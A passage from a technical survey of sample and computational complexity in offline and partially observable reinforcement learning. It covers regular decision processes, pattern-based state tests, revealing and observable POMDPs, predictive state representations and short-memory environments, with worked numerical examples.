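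A test based on L1 distance would not solve the problem, because it is hard to estimate. With 20 cells, there are about a million possible futures after each cue. Two samples of 1,000 futures from the same state would have only about one future in common, so their observed L1 distance would be close to 2 even though the true distance is zero.

The hidden parity environment shows the same contrast. With 50 bits and labels that are wrong 10% of the time, the L1 distance between its two tracks is 1.6, but the L∞ distance is about 10^−30. The data contain enough information to tell the tracks apart, but no single prefix is enough to do so.

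### Upper and lower bounds

Ignoring constants and logarithms, RegORL needs about

H/(d_min · μ∞²) episodes to learn the automaton, and

H³QC/ε² episodes to learn the policy,

and the full data set must be twice the larger of the two. Here d_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and observation that occurs under the behaviour policy. Cipollone and colleagues originally gave √H/(d_min · μ∞) for the automaton. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* found a mistake in that proof, and the correction adds a factor of √H/μ∞.

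Greater accuracy requires more episodes for learning the policy but not for learning the automaton, because ADACT-H either finds the exact automaton or fails. For a T-maze with ten cells and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 46 million episodes for the automaton and 6 million for the policy. A learner that doesn't know Q can use the upper limit 2(AO)^H, which appears only inside a logarithm, so it adds at most a factor of about H. In the infinite-horizon setting of Ronca and De Giacomo, not knowing Q raised the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε^10.

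The factor 1/d_min can make the bound larger than necessary, since a state that appears once in a million episodes may be irrelevant to a good policy. Cipollone and colleagues give a variant that sends candidates with very small samples to a catch-all state. An optimal policy rarely visits those candidates if C is small, so the total loss is at most ε/2. A term proportional to HQAOC/ε then replaces 1/d_min in the bound. The user has to supply upper limits for Q and C, or start with small guesses and double them when the algorithm fails.

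Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some regular decision processes, any learner with fewer than about

H/μ1 + CH²/ε²

episodes fails with probability at least 1/4. In their construction, the first observation sends the agent either to a noisy parity problem or to a choice between two slot machines. The behaviour policy tries one of the machines in only one of every C visits, which is where the term with C comes from. The parity problem contributes H/μ1, because its secret code has about H/2 bits and each label reveals little about them.

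A short calculation strengthens the parity part of this bound. In this construction μ1 is 4ξ, and a label that is right with probability 1/2 + ξ carries about 2.9ξ² bits when ξ is small. Learning H/2 bits therefore takes on the order of H/μ1² episodes, the same power of μ1 as in the upper bound. The important remaining gap is between μ1 and μ∞, and in the T-maze it grows exponentially with the corridor's length.

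### Comparing patterns instead of prefixes

In the T-maze, one simple fact distinguishes the two cues. After one of them, an episode contains a rewarded turn north half the time, and after the other it never does. What the agent saw in the corridor is irrelevant. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* turns this idea into a test. The user chooses a collection 𝒳 of patterns, where each pattern X is a set of possible futures, and the distance between two states is

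L𝒳 = the largest value of |p(X) − p′(X)| for any pattern X in 𝒳.

The paper calls this a language metric, because computer scientists call a set of sequences a language. If the patterns are all the single prefixes, L𝒳 equals L∞. If the patterns are all possible sets of futures, L𝒳 is half of L1. Useful collections of patterns lie between these extremes.

The paper's patterns vary in how much they specify about a single step and in how many steps they require. A pattern can specify one, two or all three of a step's action, observation and reward. It can also require several such steps in a given order, with anything in between. For example, "a rewarded turn north occurs somewhere" specifies the action and reward of one step, and "the agent picks up the key and later opens the door" requires two steps in order.

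With four actions, five observations and two rewards, there are 49 patterns that specify one or two things about one step. The pattern with the rewarded turn north gives a distance of 0.5 in the T-maze, however long the corridor is. By the formula in the proof, about 240 episodes per cue are then enough, compared with 380 million for L∞ and ten cells. Theorem 1 of the paper states this exponential gap in general form. Theorem 3 gives the number of episodes needed to learn the automaton, which is about

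log|𝒳|/(d_min · μ𝒳²)

up to further logarithms, where μ𝒳 is the smallest L𝒳 distance between two states in a layer. The theorem as printed has C/d\* instead of 1/d_min, where d\* is the smallest probability with which the optimal policy reaches any combination of state, action and observation. That makes the bound infinite in the T-maze, because the optimal policy never takes the wrong turn. The version with d_min comes from the paper's own proof.

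The user has to choose 𝒳, and a bad choice can make learning impossible. Suppose each pattern specifies only one thing about a step, such as a turn north or a reward. Both have probability 1/2 after either cue. Every such pattern then has the same probability in both states, so μ𝒳 is zero and the learner merges the two states however large the data set is. The theorem assumes that μ𝒳 is positive.

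Larger collections are safer and need only slightly more data, because |𝒳| appears inside a logarithm. In the T-maze, allowing all patterns with up to three steps raises the number of patterns from 49 to about 713,000, but the number of episodes per cue rises only from about 240 to 550. Larger collections do take more computation, because the computer has to count how often each pattern occurs.

The hidden parity environment is an extreme case, because patterns with few steps have almost equal probabilities in its two tracks. If the collection instead contained the pattern "the label equals the parity of these bits" for each possible subset of the bits, a few hundred episodes per track would be enough for 50 bits, but the learner would again have to check every subset.

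*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) allows patterns in which one event immediately follows another. The 2025 definition always allows gaps, so it can't express "this happens first", and the 2025 paper's claim that its largest collection is at least as sensitive as L∞ fails for some prefixes. A user who needs to know exactly when something happened should add the 2024 patterns.

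### Saving memory, and the experiments

The 2025 paper also gives a way to keep L∞ while storing the counts more compactly, in a small table of counters called a Count-Min-Sketch. Each row of the table uses its own random rule to assign every possible future to one of the row's counters. When a future occurs, the program adds 1 to its counter in every row. To look up a future's count, the program takes the smallest of these counters. Different futures may share a counter, so the result can be too high but never too low.

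Theorem 2 shows that about H/(d_min · μ∞²) episodes are still enough, again using the version from the proof. The memory for each sample grows only with about the square root of the sample's size. But the number of episodes still depends on μ∞, and the computing time still grows exponentially with the number of remaining steps because the test goes through all possible prefixes.

The experiments compare both variants with FlexFringe, an existing program for learning automata that relies on heuristics and has no guarantee here. The pattern method used all patterns that describe a single step. Each entry gives the average reward over 100 episodes, the number of automaton states and the time needed to learn the automaton:

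| Task and episode length | FlexFringe | Count-Min-Sketch | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy corridor, H = 5 | 1.0, 11 states, 0.03 s | 1.0, 11 states, 0.3 s | 1.0, 11 states, 0.01 s |
| T-maze, H = 5 | 0.0, 29 states, 0.11 s | 4.0, 104 states, 10.1 s | 4.0, 18 states, 0.26 s |
| Cookie, H = 9 | 1.0, 220 states, 0.36 s | 1.0, 116 states, 6.05 s | 1.0, 91 states, 0.08 s |
| Cheese maze, H = 6 | 0.69, 669 states, 19.28 s | 0.40, 1,158 states, 207.4 s | 0.87, 1,178 states, 12.11 s |
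| Mini-hall, H = 15 | 0.33, 897 states, 25.79 s | No result in 1,800 s | 0.86, 6,098 states, 29.90 s |

The highest possible reward is 4 in this T-maze and 1 in the other tasks. The T-maze's corridor always shows the same observation. In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent has to remember where it has already looked. In the cheese maze and the mini-hall, different places look the same.

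The pattern method earned at least as much reward as the others in every task, but its automata were the largest in the two hardest tasks. The mini-hall has only 12 underlying states, but the learned automaton has 6,098, partly because it has separate states for each time step. With longer episodes in the cheese maze, FlexFringe did better than the pattern method because it can learn automata with loops.

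A separate experiment lengthened the corridor of the T-maze with random observations and used only 100 episodes. The pattern method found about 2H states, the optimal number, and its running time grew linearly for corridors of up to 100 cells. With Count-Min-Sketch, the running time and the number of states grew exponentially, and the method ran out of time for episodes longer than 15 steps. With so few episodes, the threshold in Theorem 2 would be above 1, and the test could never declare two states different. The experiments must therefore have used a lower threshold, so they show that the approach works in practice but don't test the guarantee.

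### When no amount of data is enough

These guarantees assume that the behaviour policy makes the states distinguishable, but they provide no way to check this. Murjani and Patel give the example of a planner who avoids a freight route for one period after every late delivery. The records include the route and many late deliveries, but no shipment straight after one, so they can't show whether delays tend to persist, however many years they cover.

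Murjani and Patel prove that data never change the odds between two models that give the same probabilities to observations under the behaviour policy. Let w and w′ be the models' prior probabilities, and let L(h) and L′(h) be the probabilities they assign to the observations in a history h, given its actions. After h, the odds are wL(h) to w′L′(h). If L(h) = L′(h) for every history that the behaviour policy can produce, the odds remain w to w′ at every sample size.

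The earlier example, in which an agent visits every automaton state but always waits, is of this kind. The environment is a small T-maze where the agent could also run. Waiting always shows "left" or "right" at random. Running repeats the first observation in one model and shows a random one in the other. A policy that always waits reaches both memory states of the first model, each with probability 1/2. But it never produces a sequence such as "wait, see left, run, see right", which has probability 0 in the first model and 1/4 in the second.

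Their algorithm, PEC, decides whether the data could ever separate two given models:

1. It runs both automata side by side on the same actions and observations, starting from their initial states. The combined machine is called the product automaton, and each of its states is a pair with one state from each model.
2. It visits every pair that the behaviour policy can reach. At each one, it checks whether the models give different observation probabilities for any action that the policy takes.
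3. If it finds a difference, it reports that pair and action, and the data can separate the models. If it has visited every reachable pair without finding one, no amount of data from this policy will help.

For models with Q and Q′ states, this takes time proportional to QQ′AO, however long the episodes are. With about a million pairs, it took 4.65 seconds. PEC agreed with a direct comparison of all histories up to a fixed length on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried. PEC requires that the set of actions the policy might take doesn't depend on the history. If the set does depend on the history, a finite automaton must be able to track it, and the search grows accordingly.

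When PEC finds that the data can't separate two models, the user can run it again with a policy that also allows other actions. PEC then identifies the missing experiment, which in the small T-maze is a run after the first observation. This helps most when the experiment is a long sequence. In a family of corridors where the agent must take d particular actions in a row, a random policy does so with probability about 2^−d. At d = 8, five episodes of a designed experiment provided about 50 times as much evidence, measured in log odds, as five episodes of random actions. On four standard small tasks, where d was between 2 and 4, designed experiments were no better than random exploration.

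Murjani and Patel also used these four tasks to check RegORL's assumption that μ∞ is positive. In the small T-maze and the two slot-machine tasks, μ∞ was exactly zero. In the fourth task, a rotating maze, the assumption held only because the behaviour policy reached a single state at each step, so there were no two states to compare. Once the policy also took the action it had left out, μ∞ was positive in all four tasks.

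These results don't show how often the assumption fails in real data, because each behaviour policy was designed to leave out one action. A policy that sometimes tries every action in every state satisfies the assumption. A μ∞ of exactly zero can be harmless if the data cover an optimal policy. When two states have identical futures under the behaviour policy, every action in the data has the same consequences in both, so the learner loses nothing by merging them. In the T-maze with random observations, by contrast, μ∞ is tiny but not zero, and merging the two cues halves the reward.

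PEC needs the exact observation probabilities of both models. Estimating them from data introduces small errors that make almost any two models look different, so the comparison has to ignore differences below some tolerance. In the corridor tests, 600 episodes per model were enough to find a tolerance that gave the correct answer every time.

The more serious restriction is that PEC compares only two models, and both must be specified in full. A certificate that the data can separate these two does not cover any third model. RegORL has to identify the right model among all automata of a given size, and whether a data set allows this remains an open problem.

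## Hidden states that show through the observations

An agent that knows the automaton of a regular decision process can always work out the hidden state from its history. In many environments, the history doesn't determine the hidden state. For example, a machine may wear out at a moment that no one sees, and its warning light may sometimes show the wrong colour. Such an environment is a POMDP. Learning in a POMDP still takes on the order of A^H episodes in the worst case, because the secret code of actions is also a POMDP. But the observations in that problem carry no information about the hidden state. If every observation carries a little, a polynomial number of episodes can be enough.

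### Beliefs, and why planning with them is hard

An agent that knows the POMDP can keep a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. After action a and observation o, the belief b becomes

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · Σ b(s) P(s′ | s, a) / c,

where the sum runs over all states s, and c makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the light is green for a working machine and red for a worn one, and is right with probability 0.85. A working machine wears out with probability 0.1 at each step, and a worn one stays worn. If the agent is 85% sure that the machine works, it should be only 76.5% sure one step later, before it looks at the light. A green light then raises this to 95%, and a red one lowers it to 36%.

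The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is hard to solve because it can have so many states. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) describes the two obvious ways to compute a good policy for a known POMDP. One goes through all (AO)^H histories, and the other puts a grid over the beliefs, which takes a number of points exponential in S.

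In general, a much better algorithm is unlikely to exist. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Later proofs extended this to policies that are only approximately optimal. But the simplest of the 1987 constructions uses POMDPs whose observations carry no information about the hidden state, so it doesn't rule out better results when the observations are informative.

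### How much a noisy light reveals

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, measure the information in the observations with the observation matrix. It has a column for each hidden state and a row for each observation:

| | Working | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Red | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Multiplying this matrix by a belief gives the probability of each colour. The matrix's smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which it can change the length of a vector. The vector (1, 1) keeps its length and (1, −1) becomes (0.7, −0.7), so the smallest singular value is 0.7. If the light is right only half the time, all four entries are 0.5 and (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), so the smallest singular value is 0. A POMDP is α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value is at least α at every step.

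The difference between two beliefs about the machine is always a multiple of (1, −1). An agent that is 90% sure the machine works expects a green light with probability 0.78, and one that is 40% sure expects it with probability 0.43. The gap of 0.5 between the beliefs becomes a gap of 0.35 between the predictions, which is 0.7 times as large and which a learner can still measure. With α = 0, the probability of a green light is the same whether or not the machine works.

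The condition requires different mixtures of states to produce different distributions of observations, which is only possible if there are at least as many observations as states. Suppose one state always shows green, a second always shows red, and a third shows each half the time. Every pair of states looks different, but an even mixture of the first two looks exactly like the third, so α = 0. Even when every observation reveals the state, α can be small. If each state has its own 100 pictures and shows one uniformly at random, α is only 0.1, because the measure of length is smaller when probability is spread over many observations.

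Some newer papers use "revealing" differently. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) uses it to mean that every state sometimes emits an observation that identifies it with certainty. If every state does so with probability at least 0.1, α is also at least 0.1.

Suppose that in the 20-step secret code, a light after each action is meant to be green if all actions so far were correct and red otherwise, and it shows the right color with probability 0.85. To find the next action, the learner plays the part of the code it knows and then tries one of the two actions, repeating this 13 times with the same action. The majority of the 13 lights is wrong with probability about 0.001, so the learner finds the whole code in 260 episodes with probability about 97%. Without the light, it needs half a million episodes for an even chance. If α = 0.07, the light is right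 53.5% of the time, and the learner would need about 100 times as many episodes as with the better light.

### Keeping every plausible model and acting on the most favourable

That method relies on knowing the problem's structure. Liu and colleagues analyse a general algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which needs to know only S, A, O, H and a lower bound on α:

1. Start with every POMDP of the given size whose smallest singular value is at least α.
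2. Among the remaining models, find the one whose best policy has the highest predicted value, and play that policy for one episode.
3. For every model, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that it assigns to the episodes recorded so far. This is its log-likelihood.
4. Keep the models whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest, and return to step 2.

The margin β is about H(S²A + SO), roughly the number of unknown probabilities, times a logarithm. This keeps the true model in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. After K episodes, the learner picks one of its K policies at random.

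As with R-Max, the predicted value is never below the best true value, because the true model is still among the candidates. If the policy earns less than predicted, the chosen model must be wrong about some of the episodes this policy produces, and its likelihood tends to fall. A model that predicts a green light with probability 0.43 when the true probability is 0.78 loses about 0.26 in log-likelihood per light. With a margin of 10, it would be eliminated after about 40 lights.

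The same argument applies to the secret code without a light, but there it takes exponentially many rounds because each failed guess rules out only one model. Revealing observations limit how often the learner can be wrong. They let us write the probability of an episode as a product of matrices, one per step, that turn predictions about one observation into predictions about the next. These predictions vary in at most S independent directions at each step. Once the learner's policies have covered those directions, a model that fits the data must also be nearly right about untried policies, much as with the weights in whole-episode scoring. Constructing the matrices requires inverting the observation matrix, which can magnify errors by a factor of 1/α.

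Liu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes is at most a polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/α, divided by ε². Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, state the sharpest version of this bound. If the total reward is at most 1, it is

S²OA(1 + SA/O)H³/(α²ε²)

episodes, up to logarithms. They measure α in a different norm, which also gives 0.7 for the light. With 10 states, 4 actions, 40 observations, 20 steps, α = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 50 billion episodes. The best bound for an MDP with visible states gives 80,000 at the same accuracy.

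Part of this cost is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues had shown that the number of episodes must grow at least as 1/α, and Chen and colleagues raised this to 1/α², which matches the upper bound. For small α and ε, and episodes that aren't too short, a learner needs at least about

S√O·AH/(α²ε²)

episodes. In their hard case, a visible tree offers about SAH entrances to a hidden lock, and one of them leads to the good state with probability ε. The good and bad states differ in their observations by an amount proportional to α, so choosing the right entrance changes the observed frequencies by only about αε. By the square-root rule, a learner needs on the order of 1/(αε)² visits to notice this at one entrance, and it has to check all of them. The factor √O comes from spreading the difference over many observations in an unknown pattern. Apart from powers of H, the two bounds still differ by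 a factor of S√O when there are at least SA observations.

### Evidence that takes several steps

Suppose the machine's light comes on only after the agent presses a test button. The current observation then gives no information about the machine, and α = 0. To cover such cases, Liu and colleagues consider m consecutive observations. Their m-step matrix has a row for every combination of m − 1 actions and m observations, and each entry is the probability of those observations, given the state and the actions. In the button example, the condition fails for m = 1 and holds for m = 2, with α = 0.7 again if waiting and testing leave the machine unchanged. The number of states can now exceed the number of observations, because there are many more sequences than single observations.

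The learner doesn't know in advance which actions reveal the state, so OMLE follows its optimistic policy for part of the episode and then acts at random, trying every possible switching point. If only one sequence of m − 1 actions reveals the state, random actions produce it with probability A^−(m−1). The best upper bound on the number of episodes accordingly grows as A^m, and Liu and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least about A^(m−1) episodes in some cases. With 4 actions, A^m is 64 for m = 3 and about a million for m = 10. Every m-step revealing POMDP is also (m + 1)-step revealing, so a larger m covers more environments, but the guarantee then requires more episodes.

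Testing can also reduce reward. Chen and colleagues construct POMDPs in which every revealing sequence of actions earns little, so the learner can't collect evidence while acting well. If it spends n of its T episodes on tests, it loses about n reward in those episodes and up to T/√n in the others, because its remaining error is about 1/√n per episode. The total loss is smallest when n ≈ T^(2/3), and Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the resulting rate unless it accepts regret exponential in H. Over a million episodes, the regret is on the order of 10,000, before other factors. If the light were always on, so that no tests were needed, the regret could stay on the order of 1,000. The number of episodes needed to find one good policy grows as 1/ε² in both cases.

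### Beliefs that forget where they started

OMLE uses data well but takes far too long to run, because its second step has to search over all plausible POMDPs and solve the planning problem for each. Liu and colleagues estimate that a direct search takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO. For the example with 10 states and 40 observations, the exponent is 16,000, ignoring constants, and e^16,000 has nearly 7,000 digits.

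Golowich and colleagues started with the planning problem alone. They assume a condition called observability, which is close to weak revelation. For some θ > 0, any two beliefs b and b′ must satisfy

‖Mb − Mb′‖₁ ≥ θ‖b − b′‖₁,

where M is the observation matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For the light, θ = 0.7. In general, θ is at least α/√S and at most 4α√O, as Liu and colleagues show.

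Observability makes the initial belief matter less as observations accumulate. Suppose two observers watch the same machine, one 90% sure that it works and the other 50% sure. Each green light multiplies the odds that it works by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If the machine's state stays the same, after three green lights both observers are more than 99% sure, and their beliefs differ by only 0.005. A surprising light can temporarily widen the gap. Observers who are 99% and 90% sure differ by 0.09, but after a red light they are 95% and 61% sure.

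On average, though, the beliefs converge. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the true belief and one that starts from a uniform guess is at most S(1 − θ⁴)^t after t steps. With two states, this bound falls below 0.01 within 20 steps when θ = 0.7, but takes about 53,000 steps when θ = 0.1. An earlier analysis had shown only that the distance shrinks polynomially, so the agent would have had to remember more steps than an episode contains.

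The agent can therefore ignore all but the last t actions and observations, and treat this window as its state. The result is approximately an MDP with (OA)^t states, which value iteration can solve. Since t only has to grow with log(SH/ε), planning takes

H·(OA)^(C·log(SH/ε)/θ⁴)

operations for some constant C. Computer scientists call such a running time quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with a logarithm. With two hidden states, a fine grid over beliefs would be much cheaper, so the method is useful mainly when there are many states.

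Golowich and colleagues also proved that no planner can be much faster, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproven.

### Learning with short windows

An agent that doesn't know the POMDP has to learn how one window leads to the next. It therefore has to reach every hidden state that matters, without ever seeing which state it is in. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives an algorithm that does this using only observations. For each step, the algorithm picks O policies such that any other policy's distribution over observations is a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −2 and 2. Under observability, the same combinations hold for the distributions over hidden states. A random mixture of these O policies therefore reaches every hidden state at least 1/(4O²) times as often as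 any policy does.

The algorithm can choose these policies only by using its current estimate of the windows, and early estimates may miss some states. It therefore works in rounds. If its policies miss a state that some policy can reach reasonably often, the next round discovers at least one such state at some step, and the algorithm uses it to repair the estimate. There are only SH pairs of states and steps, so about SH rounds are enough. The algorithm never has to search over models, but both its computing time and its number of episodes are quasi-polynomial, at about (OA)^L with

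L = log(HSO/(εθ))/θ⁴,

up to a constant factor in the exponent. An alternative formula for L is smaller when θ is small.

For 10 states, 40 observations, 20 steps, θ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, this window is about 48 steps long. An episode has only 20 steps, so the guarantee is worse than the one for treating every history as a state. For episodes of 10,000 steps the window is still only about 74 steps, so the method becomes worthwhile in theory as episodes get longer, although 160^74 episodes would be out of the question. The two approaches compare as follows:

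| | OMLE | Learning with windows |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Polynomial for fixed m | Quasi-polynomial |
| Computing time | Exponential | Quasi-polynomial |
| More hidden states than observations? | Possible if m steps reveal the state | No |

Golowich and colleagues think that an algorithm with quasi-polynomial time and polynomially many episodes may exist, and left the question open.

### Guessing the state

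The newest planning result, in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), does not assume forgetting. It requires only that some rule guesses the state correctly from the current observation with probability at least p, whatever the state is. For the light with 85% accuracy, guessing by colour gives p = 0.85.

The planner has no way to identify which guesses are right, but the chance that all of the last five are wrong is 0.15^5, less than one in 10,000. Given the time of the last correct guess, it could start from the state guessed then and compute the exact belief from the steps since. It therefore keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, rounded to a grid, together with the recent actions, observations and guesses. This summary approximates the current belief, which may still depend on the whole history. Planning takes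 quasi-polynomial time for any fixed p.

Observability implies this condition with p proportional to θ², and weak revelation implies it with p proportional to α². The condition implies neither of them. If 100 states share 50 observations, two states to each, guessing between the two gives p = 0.5 although α and θ are both zero. A linear programme finds the best p in polynomial time, whereas computing the best θ is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues also give a POMDP with a constant α in which the effect of the initial belief takes a number of steps proportional to S to fade, so the older proof doesn't extend to that case.

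This condition does not guarantee efficient learning. A random guess among S states is right with probability 1/S, so every POMDP satisfies the condition with p = 1/S. The secret code has only two hidden states per step, which gives p = 0.5 without any light. Someone who knows the model can plan easily, but a learner who doesn't still needs on the order of A^H episodes.

### Predicting tests instead of states

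The learner never sees the hidden states, and several different POMDPs can produce the same observations, so a predictive state representation (PSR) leaves hidden states out and describes an environment only by the probabilities of tests. A test is a sequence of future observations, and its probability is the chance of seeing them if the agent takes a given sequence of actions. A PSR uses the probabilities of a set of core tests to compute the probability of every other test with a fixed linear formula.

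If a machine's condition doesn't change, the probabilities of "the next light is green" and "the next light is red" are enough to predict all later lights. If these probabilities are g and r, the probability that the next two lights are both green is 0.8725g − 0.1275r. An agent that is 90% sure the machine works has g = 0.78 and r = 0.22, so this probability is 0.6525, which matches a calculation from the belief. The rank of a PSR is the number of independent directions in which the core probabilities can vary. For a POMDP, the rank is at most S, the number of hidden states.

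PSRs include every POMDP, so learning them is also intractable in general. Chen, Bai and Mei (2022), in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, found a condition that covers most of the known learnable cases. A PSR is B-stable with parameter Λ if an error in the core probabilities grows by a factor of at most Λ when the learner uses them to predict whole futures. Weakly revealing POMDPs satisfy this with Λ ≤ √S/α. Environments in which the last m steps determine the hidden state satisfy it with Λ = 1. If the learner knows the core tests, OMLE and two other algorithms need at most about

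d·A·U·H²·Λ²·log N/ε²

episodes, where d is the rank, U is the number of action sequences in the core tests, and log N measures the size of the set of candidate models. For m-step revealing POMDPs, this lowered the dependence on the number of actions from A^(6m−4) to A^m. With 4 actions and m = 3, that is a reduction from 268 million to 64.

*Optimistic MLE* (2022), released on the same day, uses a similar condition, but its bound doesn't depend on the number of observations, so it can handle a sensor that returns any real number, such as a temperature with Gaussian noise. Neither paper addresses computing time, so the search over models remains as impractical as before.

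### Certain beliefs that the observations do not reveal

A regular decision process (RDP) is a POMDP in which an agent that knows the automaton can always tell from the history which state it is in. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* describes RDPs as the POMDPs in which the agent can have "sharp beliefs", which give one state probability 1 and the others 0.

An agent can be certain of the current state even when neither present nor future observations reveal it. In the T-maze, every corridor cell after the cue has the same distribution of observations wherever the goal is, so the observation matrix has two identical columns and α = 0. Differences between beliefs also persist, so two observers who disagree at the second cell about what the cue was disagree just as much at the junction. By then, a short window of recent observations no longer includes the cue.

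Looking m steps ahead helps only if those steps extend past the end of the corridor. From the second cell of a ten-cell corridor, the agent needs ten more moves before a reward can depend on the cue. With four actions, A^(m−1) is 4^10, or about a million, and it quadruples with every extra cell. The same maze can be easy for the RDP algorithms. If the logged data come from a policy that walks to the junction, the pattern method needs only a few hundred episodes per cue, however long the corridor is.

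Knowing which action sequences are informative can narrow this gap, because the B-stability bound depends on the number of action sequences in the core tests, and the learner doesn't have to include all A^(m−1) of them if it knows the few that are informative. In the T-maze, one informative sequence is walking to the junction and turning north. However, *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* notes that the tractable POMDP classes don't cover all RDPs, and that the PSR bounds use parameters that don't immediately carry over to RDPs.

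In the hidden parity environment, the agent's actions don't affect the bits, so a learner that knows this needs only one action sequence in its core tests. The PSR bound on the number of episodes is then polynomial, unlike the RDP bounds that compare single prefixes. The computational problem remains just as hard.

Conversely, the machine with the noisy light is easy for the POMDP methods but awkward to model as an RDP. Its condition changes at random, so almost every sequence of lights produces a slightly different belief. The number of states an automaton needs to track these beliefs exactly grows exponentially with the episode's length.

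If this machine is placed in the T-maze, the agent has to keep it running while remembering the cue. The machine again makes the exact automaton exponentially large, and the cue again means that the revealing condition needs a long lookahead. A sensible agent would use a short window of lights for the machine and a two-state automaton for the cue. But if the learner doesn't know in advance which actions are informative, neither the RDP bounds nor the revealing bounds are polynomial for this environment.

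## Short memory or a hidden type fixed at the start

Better guarantees exist when the hidden part of the past is simpler than in the T-maze with a failing machine. In some environments, the last m steps contain everything that matters. In others, each episode has one of M hidden types that stays fixed throughout, such as a patient's undiagnosed illness. The amount of data needed to learn is exponential in m or M, but not in the episode length H.

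### When the last few steps are enough

An environment has order m if the next observation and reward depend only on the last m observations and the actions since the first of them. An MDP has order 1. A robot with a camera is an example of order 2, because one picture shows its position but it takes two to show its speed. Programs that learn Atari games from the screen often receive the last four frames for the same reason.

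*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies m-step decodable POMDPs, in which a fixed but unknown function computes the hidden state from the last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them. Such a POMDP has order m, but it may have far fewer hidden states than there are windows of m steps. The case m = 1 is the block MDP, where each observation reveals the state.

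The simplest way to learn is to treat the window as the state. The next window drops the oldest observation and action and adds the newest ones. The probability of the new observation depends only on the hidden state and the action, and the old window determines the hidden state. The windows therefore form an MDP with up to O^m · A^(m−1) states at each step, and any MDP algorithm can learn it. With four actions, the numbers are:

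| | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences, A^m | 64 | 1,048,576 |
| Windows, with 10 observations | 16,000 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Windows, with 1,000 observations | 1.6 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^35 |

With 10 possible observations, m = 3, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and a total reward of at most 1, the best episodic bound for MDPs gives about 128 million episodes. With 1,000 possible observations it gives about 10^14, and a camera can produce far more than 1,000 different images.

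### Dropping the number of observations

Efroni and colleagues avoid counting windows by giving the learner a set of candidate value functions. Each candidate predicts the future reward for every window and action, and the set must contain the correct one. The learner also needs a second set, rich enough to contain the result of applying the Bellman equation to any candidate. Their algorithm, m-GOLF, first records the opening observations of some episodes to estimate what each candidate predicts for a whole episode. It then repeats three steps:

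1. Choose the remaining candidate f with the highest predicted reward, and take the policy that always picks f's best action.
2. For each step h, run one episode that follows this policy until the window for step h begins, and then takes uniformly random actions up to and including step h. Record the window, the last action, the reward and the next observation.
3. Discard every candidate whose predictions are inconsistent on these data, meaning that its value for a window is too far from the reward plus its value for the next window.

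At the end, the learner picks one of its policies at random. The number of episodes is at most about

H³ · S · A^m · log N / ε²,

where N measures the size of the second set. For 10 hidden states, a billion functions and the same H and ε as before, that is about 11 billion episodes for m = 3, and 16,384 times as many for m = 10. This is worse than counting windows when there are 10 observations, but it doesn't change when there are a million.

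The proof bounds how often the learner can be badly wrong, as in the case of whole-episode scores. When m = 1, earlier actions affect what happens from step h onward only through the hidden state. A candidate's average error is therefore the sum, over hidden states, of the probability of reaching each state times the error there, so these errors vary in only S independent directions. The argument fails for m ≥ 2 because the next action also depends on older observations in the window. Efroni and colleagues give an example with m = 2 in which the number of directions grows in proportion to O.

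The argument works again with an imaginary policy that takes over at the start of the window. This policy uses only the hidden states, observations and actions since then, and chooses each action with the same average probability as f's policy. It produces the same distribution of windows, and everything before the window matters only through the hidden state at its start, so there are S directions again. The learner can't follow this policy because it doesn't see the hidden states. But random actions match any given sequence of m actions with probability A^(−m), so the learner can use data from random actions instead if it collects A^m times as much.

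No algorithm can avoid this factor in general. For example, a problem where the agent must find a secret code of m actions is m-step decodable, because the actions so far determine whether the agent has made a mistake. Finding the code takes on the order of A^m/ε² episodes. With A = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 6,400 episodes for m = 3 and 100 million for m = 10, ignoring constant factors.

The number of observations, O, disappears from the bound only because the learner starts with a limited set of candidates. If any function of the window is possible, log N is proportional to the number of windows, so the bound again contains a factor of O^m. Efroni and colleagues conjectured that a factor polynomial in O is enough. The bound for B-stable environments in the last section implies their conjecture, because a POMDP has only about H(S²A + SO) unknown probabilities.

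Even for m = 1, a learner still incurs some regret for each distinct observation if nothing indicates which observations share a hidden state. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a lower bound on regret by treating a learner's actions as guesses about the hidden state behind each observation and counting the wrong guesses.

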